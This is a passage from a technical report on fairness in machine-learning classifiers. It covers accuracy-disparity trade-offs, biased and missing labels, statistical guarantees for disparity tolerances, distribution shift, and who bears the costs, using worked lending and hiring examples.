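The accuracy losses reported so far are measured relative to the most accurate unconstrained classifier, with accuracy judged by the labels in the data. Tightening the tolerance may leave accuracy unchanged or raise it when the model in use is less accurate than it could be, when retraining produces an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, or when the recorded labels are biased against one group.

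### A model below the curve

Suppose the lender in the second section's worked example uses a cut-off of 0.6 for everyone instead of 0.5. It approves 50% of A and 25% of B, with 70% accuracy. Lowering B's cut-off to 0.4 closes the gap in approval rates. Accuracy stays at 70% because B's cut-off moves from 0.1 above the most accurate value, 0.5, to 0.1 below it, which reduces accuracy by the same amount.

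Parity avoids a loss of accuracy here only if the baseline is the lender's current rule. The lender could instead have moved both cut-offs to 0.5 and gained 1.25 points, so parity still loses as much accuracy relative to the unconstrained classifier as before. The lender may also have a good reason for its caution. If a bad loan loses 1.5 times what a good loan earns, 0.6 is the most profitable cut-off, and the extra loans in B lose money on average.

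In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) work out when a less discriminatory alternative exists. They take a fixed population in which everyone's label is known and map every combination of selection gap and utility that a set of decisions could produce. Utility is the true positive rate minus λ times the false positive rate. If λ is the number of negatives divided by the number of positives, utility ranks classifiers in the same order as accuracy.

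With randomised decisions allowed, the map is a polygon, with the perfect classifier at the top. As the second section showed, narrowing that classifier's gap lowers accuracy in a straight line. Each changed decision narrows the gap by more in the smaller group, so for any tolerance δ below the difference in base rates,

highest accuracy = 1 − (smaller group's share) × (base-rate difference − δ).

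At zero disparity, the limit is the second section's 90% for two equal groups with base rates of 60% and 40%, and 96% if the smaller group makes up only a fifth of applicants. Laufer and colleagues prove that any classifier at or below this limit has a zero-disparity alternative that is at least as accurate. For a classifier above the limit, the smallest possible gap is the δ at which the line reaches its accuracy, so a lender with equal groups and 95% accuracy could get down to 10 points. (The theorem as printed gives an expression for utility in place of this gap.)

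Few lenders predict repayment with 90% accuracy, so the theorem refutes the argument that arithmetic alone makes a disparity unavoidable. But it shows little about what a firm can achieve, because the polygon is drawn as if the firm already knew who will repay.

The first section's lender had 79% accuracy and a 20-point gap. In hindsight, it could have rejected the 90 defaulters it approved in A and approved 110 of the 120 repayers it rejected in B. Both selection rates would then have been 51%, and accuracy would have risen to 89%. But when the lender made its decisions, its files may have contained nothing to distinguish those 110 people from the others it rejected. Using only the probabilities it had, the lender reached 76% accuracy at parity. Laufer and colleagues warn that zero-disparity alternatives are not always available or easy to find.

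Hindsight also makes it easy to produce an alternative that looks good only on known data. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that approves everyone with a positive label in the old data and everyone who has applied since. If no two applicants are identical, this rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and zero disparity on the new data, but it is useless for lending. Developers normally expose such rules by testing them on data they have held back, but a court comparing two models has no such data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by how it can reasonably be projected to perform on future applicants. Results on known data are a fair guide when both models are of the same type, but a complex neural network that beats a simple regression on those data may just have memorised them.

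Finding the exact minimum gap at a given accuracy is also computationally hard, even for a firm that knows every applicant's true probability. If applicants with identical details must receive the same decision, approving each block of them adds a fixed amount to the signed gap. Choosing blocks whose amounts cancel exactly is a version of the subset-sum problem, which has no known fast solution in general. But the same paper shows that a firm that knows these probabilities can get as close to the minimum as it likes in reasonable time.

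### Retraining and keeping the least disparate model

Training usually involves chance, because the developer splits the data at random and many algorithms start from a random seed. Two runs of the same procedure can produce equally accurate models that decide differently about many individuals, and so have different gaps. Researchers call this model multiplicity. A developer can therefore train many models, discard any that are not accurate enough, and keep the one with the smallest gap.

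A tighter tolerance can reduce accuracy by little or nothing, partly because the trade-off curve is often nearly flat close to the unconstrained classifier. In the worked example, giving up 0.1 points of accuracy can reduce the gap from 25 points to 18, and giving up half a point can reduce it to 9.

Laufer and colleagues tried the search on the Adult data. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions, either on resampled data or with new random seeds. They then drew 100 of these, picked the one with the smallest selection gap on one part of the data, and tested it on another part. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100.

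| Model and source of variation | Change in selection gap | Change in utility | Chosen model also had the smallest gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% of runs |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

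The reductions in disparity were consistent across repetitions but mostly small. The random forest, which started with the widest gap, improved least. On German Credit, which has few records and a small starting gap, the search had no reliable effect. The model it chose from 100 had the smallest gap on test data in under 2% of runs, compared with 1% for a random pick. Even on Adult, an honest search often rejected a model that later proved to have a smaller gap, so Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing firms for considering and rejecting such models.

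Because another run might always do better, a firm also needs a reason to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, supply one. The firm states what it costs to train a model and what a one-point reduction in disparity is worth to it. The ratio of the two is a threshold γ, and the firm should stop when it expects the next model to reduce the gap by less than γ. That expected reduction is

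(chance that the next model beats the best so far) × (average improvement if it does).

Disparity cannot fall below zero, so the improvement is at most u, the smallest gap found so far. Hays and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance of beating the best of t models:

1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)), for t of at least 2.

With probability at least 1 − α, this limit holds for all t at once, so the firm can check its results after each run and stop at any time without invalidating the guarantee. It stops once u times the limit is below γ. The table uses α = 0.05 and assumes the smallest gap so far is 8 points.

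| Models trained | Average chance that the next is the best yet | Upper limit on that chance | Upper limit on the expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 43.9% | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 1.0% | 7.4% | 0.59 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.08 points |

The second column follows from symmetry, since each of t + 1 independent models is equally likely to be the best. The limit is higher because it allows for an unlucky start to the search. A firm with a threshold of 0.1 points would have to train about 770 models. If the firm can assume that better models are at least as rare as worse ones, the average improvement is at most u/2, and the search ends sooner.

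The rule uses measured gaps, and the smallest of these is partly due to chance. Hays and colleagues therefore assume that chance lowers each new smallest measurement by at least as much as it lowered the previous one, so the true gap falls no faster than the measured gap.

The stopping rule was tested on the Adult dataset, employment records from Alabama and mortgage applications from New York, with about four million models trained in all. The gap between white people and everyone else was typically about 20 percentage points larger in the most disparate model than in the least, while accuracy varied by less than five points in nearly every case. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a point on average. The rule usually continued for tens of models past the ideal stopping point, and for longer with logistic regression and on the mortgage data.

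A five-point range in accuracy matters, since it is four times the accuracy lost to full parity in the worked example. Each model was trained on part of a sample of just 3,000 records, and models vary more when trained on so few. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions of records, and Hays and colleagues expect less variation with that much data, and therefore less benefit from retraining. Each run would also cost far more than the $0.00004 they estimate for theirs.

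The guarantee covers only further runs of the same training procedure. It can show that more retraining would help little, but not that the same is true of other inputs, another type of model or a method that targets the gap directly. This limits its value as evidence that a firm has searched hard enough for alternatives, as US discrimination law may require it to do.

### When the labels are wrong

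So far, accuracy has meant agreement with the recorded labels. If those labels are biased against a group, a classifier that agrees with them less often may make better decisions.

Suppose an employer trains a classifier on a manager's ratings of past workers, 2,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. Half of each group had strong applications. Of the strong applicants, 80% were good workers, compared with 20% of the weak ones. The most accurate rule accepts strong applicants from both groups and is right 80% of the time. But the manager rated half of B's good workers as poor. The records therefore show 200 good workers and 300 poor ones among B's 500 strong applicants, so the classifier learns to reject everyone in B.

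An equal opportunity limit corrects this. The table shows what happens as the employer tightens the tolerance on the gap in true positive rates, measured with the manager's ratings.

| Tolerance | Accepted from B | Accuracy on the manager's ratings | Accuracy on true performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 points or more | 0 | 78.3% | 70% |
| 40 points | 250 | 76.7% | 75% |
| 0 | 500 | 75.0% | 80% |

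The employer sees only the third column, which looks like an ordinary trade-off. The limit works because the manager's errors were equally common among B's strong and weak applicants. They halved the number of good workers recorded in B, but 80% of those recorded still had strong applications, the same share as in A. The best rule therefore meets the limit exactly. A classifier that rejects everyone in B could meet the limit only by also rejecting everyone in A, which would add far more mistakes.

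Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove this in general. Let r be B's share of the population and η the chance that a person's true label contradicts the best classifier's decision. A true positive from B stays in the training data with probability β₊ and a true negative with probability β₋, and a fraction ν of the remaining positives carry a negative label. The most accurate classifier on the biased data that satisfies equal opportunity is the truly best one if

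(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The constrained classifier rejects everyone if the first inequality fails and accepts everyone if the second fails. Both inequalities hold, however severe the bias is, when B makes up at most a third of the population and η is below one quarter. In the hiring example, the quantities in the two inequalities come to 0.33 and 0.67.

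A developer has to know what kind of bias affected the data before choosing a limit to correct it. Equalized odds fails in the hiring example because the good workers whom the manager rated as poor count as false positives when the classifier accepts them. The best rule then has a recorded false positive rate of 40% in B and 20% in A. Demographic parity fails when B's positive cases are missing from the data. If half of them are missing, a perfect classifier that would select half of each group selects only a third of the remaining B records. Blum and Stangl write that parity has similar problems when cases are mislabelled, but it would work in the hiring example, since the best rule there accepts half of each group.

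The theorem also assumes unlimited data, equal true base rates and equally noisy labels in both groups. It assumes that the bias affects only B and doesn't depend on a person's other characteristics. If B's true base rate were lower, the best classifier would generally have unequal true positive rates, so it would violate the limit. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any family of classifiers, but requires the most accurate classifier in the family to be robust and already fair.

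Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, ran simulations in which they could compare decisions with unbiased labels. In one set, they treated the recorded outcomes in COMPAS as the truth, selected cases so that both groups had equal base rates, and then added bias to the labels. They measured disparity by the ratio of selection rates and accuracy by a weighted F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary classifier when scored against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when scored against the unbiased ones, and their lead grew with the amount of bias.

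In a repeat of the test without equalised base rates, enforcing fairness reduced accuracy when label bias was mild and improved it only when the bias was severe. In another simulation, the training data contained too few positive cases from the protected group. Two standard methods that enforced parity on those data overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. A third method, which equalised average predictions on a large unlabelled sample, kept selection rates nearly equal.

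According to the meta-review of *Unlocking Fairness* for the 2019 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reviewers praised the ideas but were dissatisfied with the experiments. One reviewer objected that the third method assumes the unlabelled sample is fair. The simulations show that biased labels can reverse the apparent trade-off, but not how often they do so in practice.

The employer in the example cannot answer that question from the recorded labels, because the accuracy figures would be the same if the manager's ratings were right. Answering it requires outside evidence. Blum and Stangl point to crimes for which groups have very different arrest rates although they offend at similar rates. Without such evidence, any claim that a tighter tolerance raises or lowers true accuracy rests on an assumption about the labels.

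### When outcomes are missing

Even when the recorded labels are correct, others may be missing, a problem known as selective labels. A lender sees repayment only for the applicants it approved, and a court sees misconduct on release only for the defendants it released. The lender can still measure its selection gap, which does not depend on repayment, but it cannot directly tell whether another rule would be more accurate for the people it turned down.

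Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask what a lender can establish without assuming anything about how past approvals were made. They look for an alternative to the current algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and has no larger selection gap. Their method fills in each missing label with the outcome that would make the current algorithm right, which is the least favorable case for any alternative. An alternative that meets both conditions in this case would meet them whatever the missing outcomes were.

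Suppose an algorithm recommends rejecting a certain type of applicant, but loan officers have often approved these applicants anyway. Each group has 1,000 applicants in total.

| Applicants of this type | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 19 | 41 |
| Approved and defaulted | 6 | 14 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 5 | 15 |
| Fewest mistakes avoided by approving all | 8 | 12 |

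Even if every applicant with an unknown outcome would have defaulted, approving the whole type avoids 8 mistakes in A and 12 in B, so accuracy rises by at least 0.8 points in A and 1.2 in B. B's selection rate rises by four points more than A's. If A's selection rate was at least four points higher than B's before the change, the new rule increases accuracy and reduces the disparity. If the officers had approved only half as many of these applicants, the unknown outcomes could have outweighed the known ones, and the test would have been inconclusive.

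Liu and colleagues prove that when the test succeeds, a single alternative improves accuracy in both groups by a guaranteed amount. They also prove that no other rule with an equally small gap can guarantee a larger improvement. The alternative does not use group membership as an input. When the test fails, the current algorithm could be on the trade-off frontier for some pattern of missing outcomes, so it is impossible to prove from the data that a better one exists.

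The result requires both observed repayments and observed defaults among every type of applicant. A lender that has always followed its algorithm has no outcomes for the types it rejects, so it can't use the result. The result also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy measured by the share of mistakes and disparity by selection rates.

Under stronger assumptions, Liu and colleagues can estimate the whole frontier and test statistically for a less disparate alternative. They assume that, among applicants with the same recorded details, approval was unrelated to group or to whether they would repay, and that everyone had some chance of approval. The lender can then weight each observed outcome by one over the probability of observing it. If one type of applicant had a 25% chance of approval, each approved applicant of that type counts as four. These assumptions are plausible if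 approvals were partly random, but they can fail if loan officers relied on interviews or documents that the data do not record. The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026, and the software, the applications to real data and the statistical procedure for the assumption-free test are still in progress.

### Better data or a better model

The remedy for a poor tradeoff between accuracy and disparity depends on whether the data or the model causes it. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) separate the two causes in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*. Aleatoric discrimination comes from the data. They measure it by the highest accuracy any classifier could reach within the disparity limits, given perfect knowledge of the population and unlimited computing power. Epistemic discrimination comes from the model, and they measure it by how far the model's accuracy falls short of that maximum.

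Wang and colleagues search over each group's error rates, as Chai and colleagues do in the second section, because computing the maximum directly would mean searching every possible classifier. They rule out many unachievable combinations of error rates by requiring that decisions carry no more information about a person's group and label than the inputs do. They repeatedly tighten this requirement, which brings an upper bound closer to the true maximum.

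On standard datasets such as Adult and COMPAS, the best existing methods came close to the bound, so a new algorithm could add little. When some values were missing from the data, and more often for one group than another, the bound became worse and methods for reducing disparity became much less effective. Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer with such data gains more from collecting the missing values than from choosing a more complex model. More data on a group will not help, however, if the type of model cannot represent that group's patterns.

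The worked example shows how much missing information can matter. Suppose the lender knows group B's base rate of 40% but nothing about individual applicants in B.

| What the lender knows | Gap without a limit | Accuracy without a limit | Accuracy at exact parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate for B, the usual details for A | 62.5 points | 65.6% | 60% |
| The usual details for both groups | 25 points | 71.25% | 70% |
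| Every applicant's future outcome | 20 points | 100% | 90% |

If the lender knows only B's base rate, it rejects everyone in B and can reach parity only by approving half of them at random. Even without a limit on disparity, collecting the same details for B as for A raises accuracy and narrows the gap. Requiring parity then lowers accuracy by 1.25 points instead of 5.6.

Better data can also increase the accuracy lost to parity, though. With perfect foresight, the loss rises to 10 points. Accuracy at parity still improves with each improvement in the data, so the lender has good reason to collect better data. But the calculation treats the recorded labels as true. If the employer with the biased manager collected ten times as many ratings from that manager, the classifier would only become more certain to reject everyone in B.

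## Does the tolerance still hold for people the classifier has not seen?

A developer can measure disparity only in a sample, but the tolerance is meant to hold for everyone the classifier will judge later. When enforcing the tolerance lowers accuracy, training produces a classifier whose measured disparity is right at the tolerance. Because of sampling error, its disparity on new people then exceeds the tolerance about half the time. More data makes the excess smaller, and a stricter tolerance during training makes it less frequent, but both benefits can disappear if the population changes.

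### How many people it takes

Suppose a lender approves about half of the applicants in each of two groups and measures the selection rates on n people per group. Each measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.25/n), so the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(0.5/n). With 1,000 people per group, that is 2.2 points. To be 95% confident that the true gap in favour of A is below δ, the lender needs

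measured gap + 1.645 × √(0.5/n) < δ.

For a tolerance of 0.05, this takes about 540 people per group if the measured gap is zero and about 3,400 if it is 0.03. A two-sided 95% interval, which guards against a gap in either direction, raises these numbers to about 770 and 4,800. The table gives the one-sided version for other sample sizes.

| People per group | Allowance for sampling error | Largest measured gap that supports a 5-point promise |
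|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.2 points | none |
| 540 | 5.0 points | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 3,400 | 2.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 4.6 points |

The training tolerance therefore has to be stricter than the promised one. A lender with 3,400 people per group who promises 5 points should train to 3 points at most. In the second section's worked example, that margin lowers accuracy by a further 0.17 points. Even then, a classifier whose true gap is exactly 3 points would pass a check on 3,400 new people per group only half the time, so a lender who wants to pass reliably needs more people or an even lower target.

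The precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 10,000 people in A and 500 in B, the allowance is 3.8 points, and raising A to a million reduces it only to 3.7. Limits on true positive rates need more data because they use only the people whose true outcome is positive. If 40% of B's applicants would repay, a sample of 540 repayers requires 1,350 applicants. Comparing more groups also increases the largest gap expected by chance. If a lender approves exactly half of each of four groups in the long run and measures 1,000 people from each, the largest gap between any two groups will average about 3.3 points.

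### Fitting the limit to the sample

The calculation assumes that the developer chose the classifier before seeing these people's data. If the same data helped to choose it, the measured gap will tend to be too small. Suppose a developer has 100 models, each with a true gap of 5 points, and measures them on 1,000 people per group. If the measurement errors were independent, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one model showed a gap below 1 point. A developer who searches many models for one with low disparity therefore needs a final check on fresh data. So does a developer who trains a flexible model under a disparity limit, because training compares far more than 100 possibilities. The guarantee for the reweighting game of Agarwal and colleagues allows for this with a term that shrinks as each group's sample grows.

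Choosing only the cut-offs of a finished model leaves much less room for overfitting, but it still puts the gap at the limit. In *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) ran 1,000 simulations with 12,800 training cases and a tolerance of 5 points on the selection gap. The gap averaged 5.0 points with a standard deviation of 1.3, so roughly half of the classifiers presumably exceeded the limit. They also prove that, with high probability, their method exceeds the tolerance by no more than an amount proportional to 1/√n. With a target of zero, the average gap fell from 6.6 points with 100 training cases to 1.0 point with 12,800.

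### Cut-offs with a built-in margin

Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, build the margin into the choice of cut-offs, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. To limit the true positive gap, their method works as follows:

1. Score a set of labelled people with a finished model, and sort the scores of the truly positive people in each group.
2. Consider every pair of cut-offs that uses one of these scores for each group, and calculate the chance that the true gap exceeds the tolerance. Discard the pair if this chance is above a chosen risk r.
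3. Among the remaining pairs, choose the one with the lowest estimated error.

If a group's cut-off is the k-th lowest of n scores, the share of all the group's truly positive people who score below it is unknown. The second step works because the probability distribution of this share depends only on k and n, provided that scores vary continuously.

At least one pair of cut-offs is sure to qualify if each group has at least log(r/2)/log(1 − δ) truly positive people, which is only 72 for a 5-point tolerance and a 5% risk. This minimum is so low because it comes from a pair that puts both cut-offs at the highest score on file and so approves almost nobody. Cut-offs that approve about half of the truly positive people need roughly 770 such people in each group, the same as in the two-sided calculation above. A small sample can therefore guarantee a qualifying pair without giving the lender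 a useful classifier.

Li and colleagues compared the classifier with FairBayes, a plug-in method, meaning that it chooses cut-offs as if the estimated probabilities were exact. They drew samples of 1,000 people from an artificial population in which about 120 of every 1,000 people belong to the smaller group and are truly positive. The table gives the 95th percentile of the true positive gap, the value that the gap exceeded in one run out of 20.

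| Tolerance | FairBayes: 95th-percentile gap | FaiREE: 95th-percentile gap | FairBayes: accuracy | FaiREE: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 26.5 points | 7.3 points | 66.3% | 62.1% |
| 12 points | 29.7 points | 11.5 points | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| 16 points | 31.6 points | 15.7 points | 64.6% | 66.9% |

FaiREE met its guarantee at every tolerance, while FairBayes had gaps of two or three times the tolerance in its worst runs. Meeting the guarantee lowered accuracy by about four points at the strictest tolerance, probably because few useful cut-offs qualified with so few people. At the loosest tolerance, FaiREE was more accurate than FairBayes. FairBayes became less accurate as its tolerance loosened, so it cannot have found the best rule at every tolerance.

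On the Adult data, which have about 45,000 usable records, the margin barely reduced accuracy. With a tolerance of 7 points on the true positive gap, FaiREE had a 95th-percentile gap of 6.5 points and 84.5% accuracy, against 14.0 points and 84.7% for FairBayes. But when FaiREE also had to keep the false positive gap within 7 points, its accuracy fell to 51.2%, far below the roughly 75% from predicting a low income for everyone. With a tolerance of 10 points on both measures, its accuracy was again 84.5%. Tightening a guaranteed limit by a few points can thus turn a negligible loss of accuracy into a very large one, because the sample no longer supports any sensible cut-offs.

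Hou and Zhang state the margin explicitly. To keep the true gap below δ, their procedure keeps the measured gap below δ − ε, where ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and doesn't depend on how scores are distributed. Their proven formula for ε is extremely conservative. For a limit on the gap in true positive rates with 95% confidence, an ε of 5 points requires about 57 million truly positive people per group. They did not try to find the smallest valid margin, and their experiments used a much smaller margin than the formula gives, about 7 points in the main simulation.

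That simulation used 1,000 people to train the model and another 1,000 to set the margin. With a tolerance of 8 points and no access to group membership, Hou and Zhang's procedure had a 95th-percentile gap of 9.1 points, slightly over the limit. The 95th-percentile gap was 20.2 points for a plug-in rule and 15.7 for another rival, although both kept the average gap fairly near 8. Hou and Zhang's procedure had a higher error rate than the plug-in rule, 31.2% against 27.2%, but it also kept the gap much smaller. When they set their tolerance to 20 points, their 95th-percentile gap was 19.8 points, close to the plug-in rule's, and their error rate was only 25.3%. Comparing methods by the tolerance set, instead of the gap they reliably achieve, therefore favors methods that exceed the tolerance.

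### Refusing to return a classifier

Sometimes the data can't support the promise at all. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, designed algorithms that return "No Solution Found" in such cases. They call them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, such as the selection gap minus the tolerance, and a maximum risk r. The algorithm must then satisfy

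probability that g(classifier) ≤ 0 is at least 1 − r,

where the probability is over the random sample of training data. The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses the first part to choose a candidate that is accurate and likely to pass the coming test. It uses the second part only for the safety test, which calculates an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns no classifier.

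The safety test can use Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any distribution of bounded quantities, or Student's t-test, which is only approximately valid but needs less data. In the lender's case, certifying a 5-point limit when the measured gap is zero requires about 1,200 people per group with Hoeffding's inequality and 540 with the normal approximation. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such an approximation quasi-Seldonian.

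A test of Seldonian algorithms used the entrance-exam scores and later grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students. The classifiers predicted whether a student's grade average would be above 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness between men and women, with a permitted 5% risk of violating the definition. Across 250 trials at each amount of data, only the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five definitions, and they did so without a significant loss of accuracy. Fairlearn, which implements the reweighting game, and the covariance limit of Zafar and colleagues each produced unfair classifiers under at least one definition. Neither method guarantees fairness for new people with a particular probability, so the result shows the lack of that guarantee more than a flaw in how the methods work.

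An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy the guarantee, just as rejecting everyone satisfies a disparity limit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) therefore adds a second requirement: if an acceptable classifier exists, the probability of returning one must approach 1 as the data grow. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the Seldonian paper, suggests going back to an existing solution when the test fails, but acknowledges that the approach suits problems where returning nothing is permissible. A lender still has to decide on loans when the test fails. If it goes back to an old classifier with a 20-point gap, applicants still face that gap, because the guarantee covers only the classifiers the algorithm returns.

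The certificate also covers only one attempt. Suppose a developer keeps testing new candidates, each with a gap right at the edge of the tolerance, and uses fresh safety data each time. Each candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes in 20 attempts is 64%. Anyone relying on such a certificate therefore needs to know how many attempts came before it.

### How much the tolerance slows learning

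A tolerance lowers the best achievable accuracy and may also make the best classifier harder to learn from limited data. An ordinary learner has to estimate people's probabilities near a known cut-off of one half, while a learner under a binding limit also has to estimate the cut-offs.

Zeng and colleagues calculate how fast any learning method can approach the best classifier within the tolerance, judged on the least favourable population. This is known as a minimax result. For a limit on the selection gap, they prove that the extra error is at least a constant times

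n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)).

The first term is the same as in ordinary classification. It depends on the number of inputs d and on β, which measures how smoothly the probabilities vary with the inputs. The second term comes from having to locate the cut-offs. γ describes how thinly people are spread around the cut-offs, in that the share within a small distance ε of them is at most proportional to ε^γ.

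The second term matters only when γ is above 1 + d/(2β), meaning that very few people are near the cut-offs. Moving a cut-off then barely changes the selection rate, so a small sampling error in the rate becomes a large error in the cut-off. This slows learning in what is normally the easy case, where hardly anyone is difficult to classify. With d = 4, β = 1 and γ = 4, reducing the extra error tenfold takes about 40 times as much data, compared with 16 times for ordinary classification at the same γ. The tolerance doesn't slow learning when probabilities are evenly spread, as in the worked example, because γ is then 1. It also doesn't slow learning when the unconstrained classifier already meets the limit, or when the best rule needs a lottery because a block of people sits exactly on the cut-off. In the lottery case, the jump in selection rates makes the cut-off easy to find.

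These results use a lenient measure of extra error. When the limit is binding, Zeng and colleagues add a penalty equal to the amount by which the classifier exceeds the tolerance, multiplied by t from the second section, so a classifier that slightly breaks the limit can still score well. Hou and Zhang object that this may understate the difficulty, and they count only methods that stay within the tolerance with high probability. Their standard is more relevant to a developer who has promised to stay within the tolerance, but the safety margin it requires lowers accuracy by roughly t times the margin. Their bound on the extra error includes a term of this kind, which shrinks only as 1/√n.

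The theory gives rates of improvement only up to unknown constants, so a lender can't use it to work out how many records to collect. Zeng and colleagues also ran their method on the Adult data with three inputs. For tolerances from 2 to 14 points, the average selection gap was 0.4 to 0.7 points below the limit, so the tolerance was not hard to meet with tens of thousands of records and a simple model.

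### When predictions stand in for outcomes

Some checks fail no matter how many people the developer has data on. Because of the selective-labels problem described in the previous section, a lender learns who repays only among the applicants it approves. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) that the equal opportunity gap among approved applicants is always zero, because every repayer in that set got a loan. The measured gap would be zero even if the lender turned down most of the applicants in group B who would have repaid and none of those in group A.

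One remedy is to predict the missing outcomes and include them in the calculation. The true gap can then exceed the measured gap by up to the difference in prediction error between groups. To keep the true gap in accuracy within 5 points, Valdrighi and colleagues require the measured gap and that difference to be at most 2.5 points each, though any other split that adds up to 5 would also work. Their conditions for equal opportunity are stricter.

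*Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) measures how badly such a substitution can fail. It studies systems that predict people's outcomes and then make the best decisions they can under a demographic parity constraint on those predictions. On US income data, the constraint appeared to eliminate the disparity by every measure available at decision time, but about a third of the original disparity remained when measured against true outcomes. For example, an initial gap of 15 points would appear to be zero when it was actually about 5. According to the paper, the remaining disparity comes from prediction error, and more data does not resolve it. A larger margin for sampling error would therefore not address the cause.

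### When the population changes

Everything so far assumes that new people come from the same population as the sample. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens when base rates change by different amounts in different groups, for example because a recession hits one group harder. They assume that repayers in a group still look like earlier repayers in that group, and defaulters like earlier defaulters. A fixed classifier then keeps its true and false positive rates in each group, so equalized odds and equal opportunity still hold exactly as before. Demographic parity does not carry over, because a group's selection rate, b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR, changes with its base rate b.

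In the worked example at exact parity, TPR is 67% in group A and 75% in group B, and FPR is 25% in A and 33% in B. So a one-point change in either group's base rate moves that group's selection rate by 0.42 points.

| Base rates (A, B) | Selection rates (A, B) | Selection gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% (as in training) | 50%, 50% | 0 | 8.3 points |
| 60%, 30% | 50%, 45.8% | 4.2 points | 8.3 points |
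| 50%, 30% | 45.8%, 45.8% | 0 | 8.3 points |
| 48%, 32% | 45%, 46.7% | 1.7 points | 8.3 points |

Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier with any predictive value can satisfy exact parity both before and after such a change only if the two base rates move in a particular ratio. Here, that means they must move by the same number of points. The last row, where both base rates fall by a fifth, shows that proportional changes are not harmless, although Asiaee and Aryan treat them as harmless in one remark. The more informative the classifier, the more its selection rates move with the base rates.

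Error-rate limits are still not always the safer choice, because they take longer to check. A lender can detect a drift in its selection rates within weeks, since it needs only its own decisions and the applicants' groups, and it can then search for new cut-offs. Asiaee and Aryan propose a correction that also estimates the new base rates from unlabelled applicants and adjusts the probabilities to suit the new population. If their assumption holds, an equal opportunity limit still holds without adjustment, but the lender can't confirm this until it knows which loans were repaid. If the link between people's details and their outcomes changes, for instance because a steady job no longer predicts repayment as well as it did, either kind of limit may be broken.

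*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) criticises existing methods for handling only one kind of change or for needing to know the new population in advance. It proposes training classifiers whose behaviour stays stable as the groups' make-up changes. Without such a guarantee, a lender has to leave room for change as well as for sampling error. With 3,400 people per group and a measured gap of 3 points, sampling error already takes up the other 2 points of a 5-point tolerance. If B's base rate then fell by about 5 points more than A's, the lender would need another 2 points to allow for that change.

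## Who bears the cost of a tighter tolerance?

A lender can narrow a gap in selection rates by approving more people in the worse-off group, fewer in the better-off group, or both. The table shows how each option would meet a 5-point tolerance in the worked example from the second section, with 1,000 applicants in each group.

| How the lender narrows the gap | Approvals in A | Approvals in B | Would-be repayers approved | Accuracy |
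|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 625 | 375 | 713 | 71.25% |
| More approvals in B | 625 | 575 | 797 | 69.65% |
| Both | 525 | 475 | 705 | 70.45% |
| Fewer approvals in A | 425 | 375 | 597 | 69.65% |

Approving more people in B and approving fewer in A give exactly the same accuracy, but the first policy makes 400 more loans. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because a bad loan and a missed customer count as equal mistakes. When measured by group, accuracy falls by 3.2 points in B under the first policy and by 3.2 points in A under the second. This shows which group's decisions changed, but not whether those people gained or lost. To show that, a developer has to report each group's selection rate before and after the change.

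A tighter tolerance also harms parties outside both groups. Of the 200 extra loans in B, 116 end in default, and the lender bears that loss. In bail decisions, the public suffers the extra crime that Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated.

A developer who maximises accuracy within the tolerance gets whichever mix of changes loses the least accuracy. In this example, if the two groups are the same size, their cut-offs move equally far in opposite directions. If the sizes differ, the cut-off moves further in the smaller group. When that is the better-off group, the lender narrows the gap mostly by turning people down.

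### Two datasets, two outcomes

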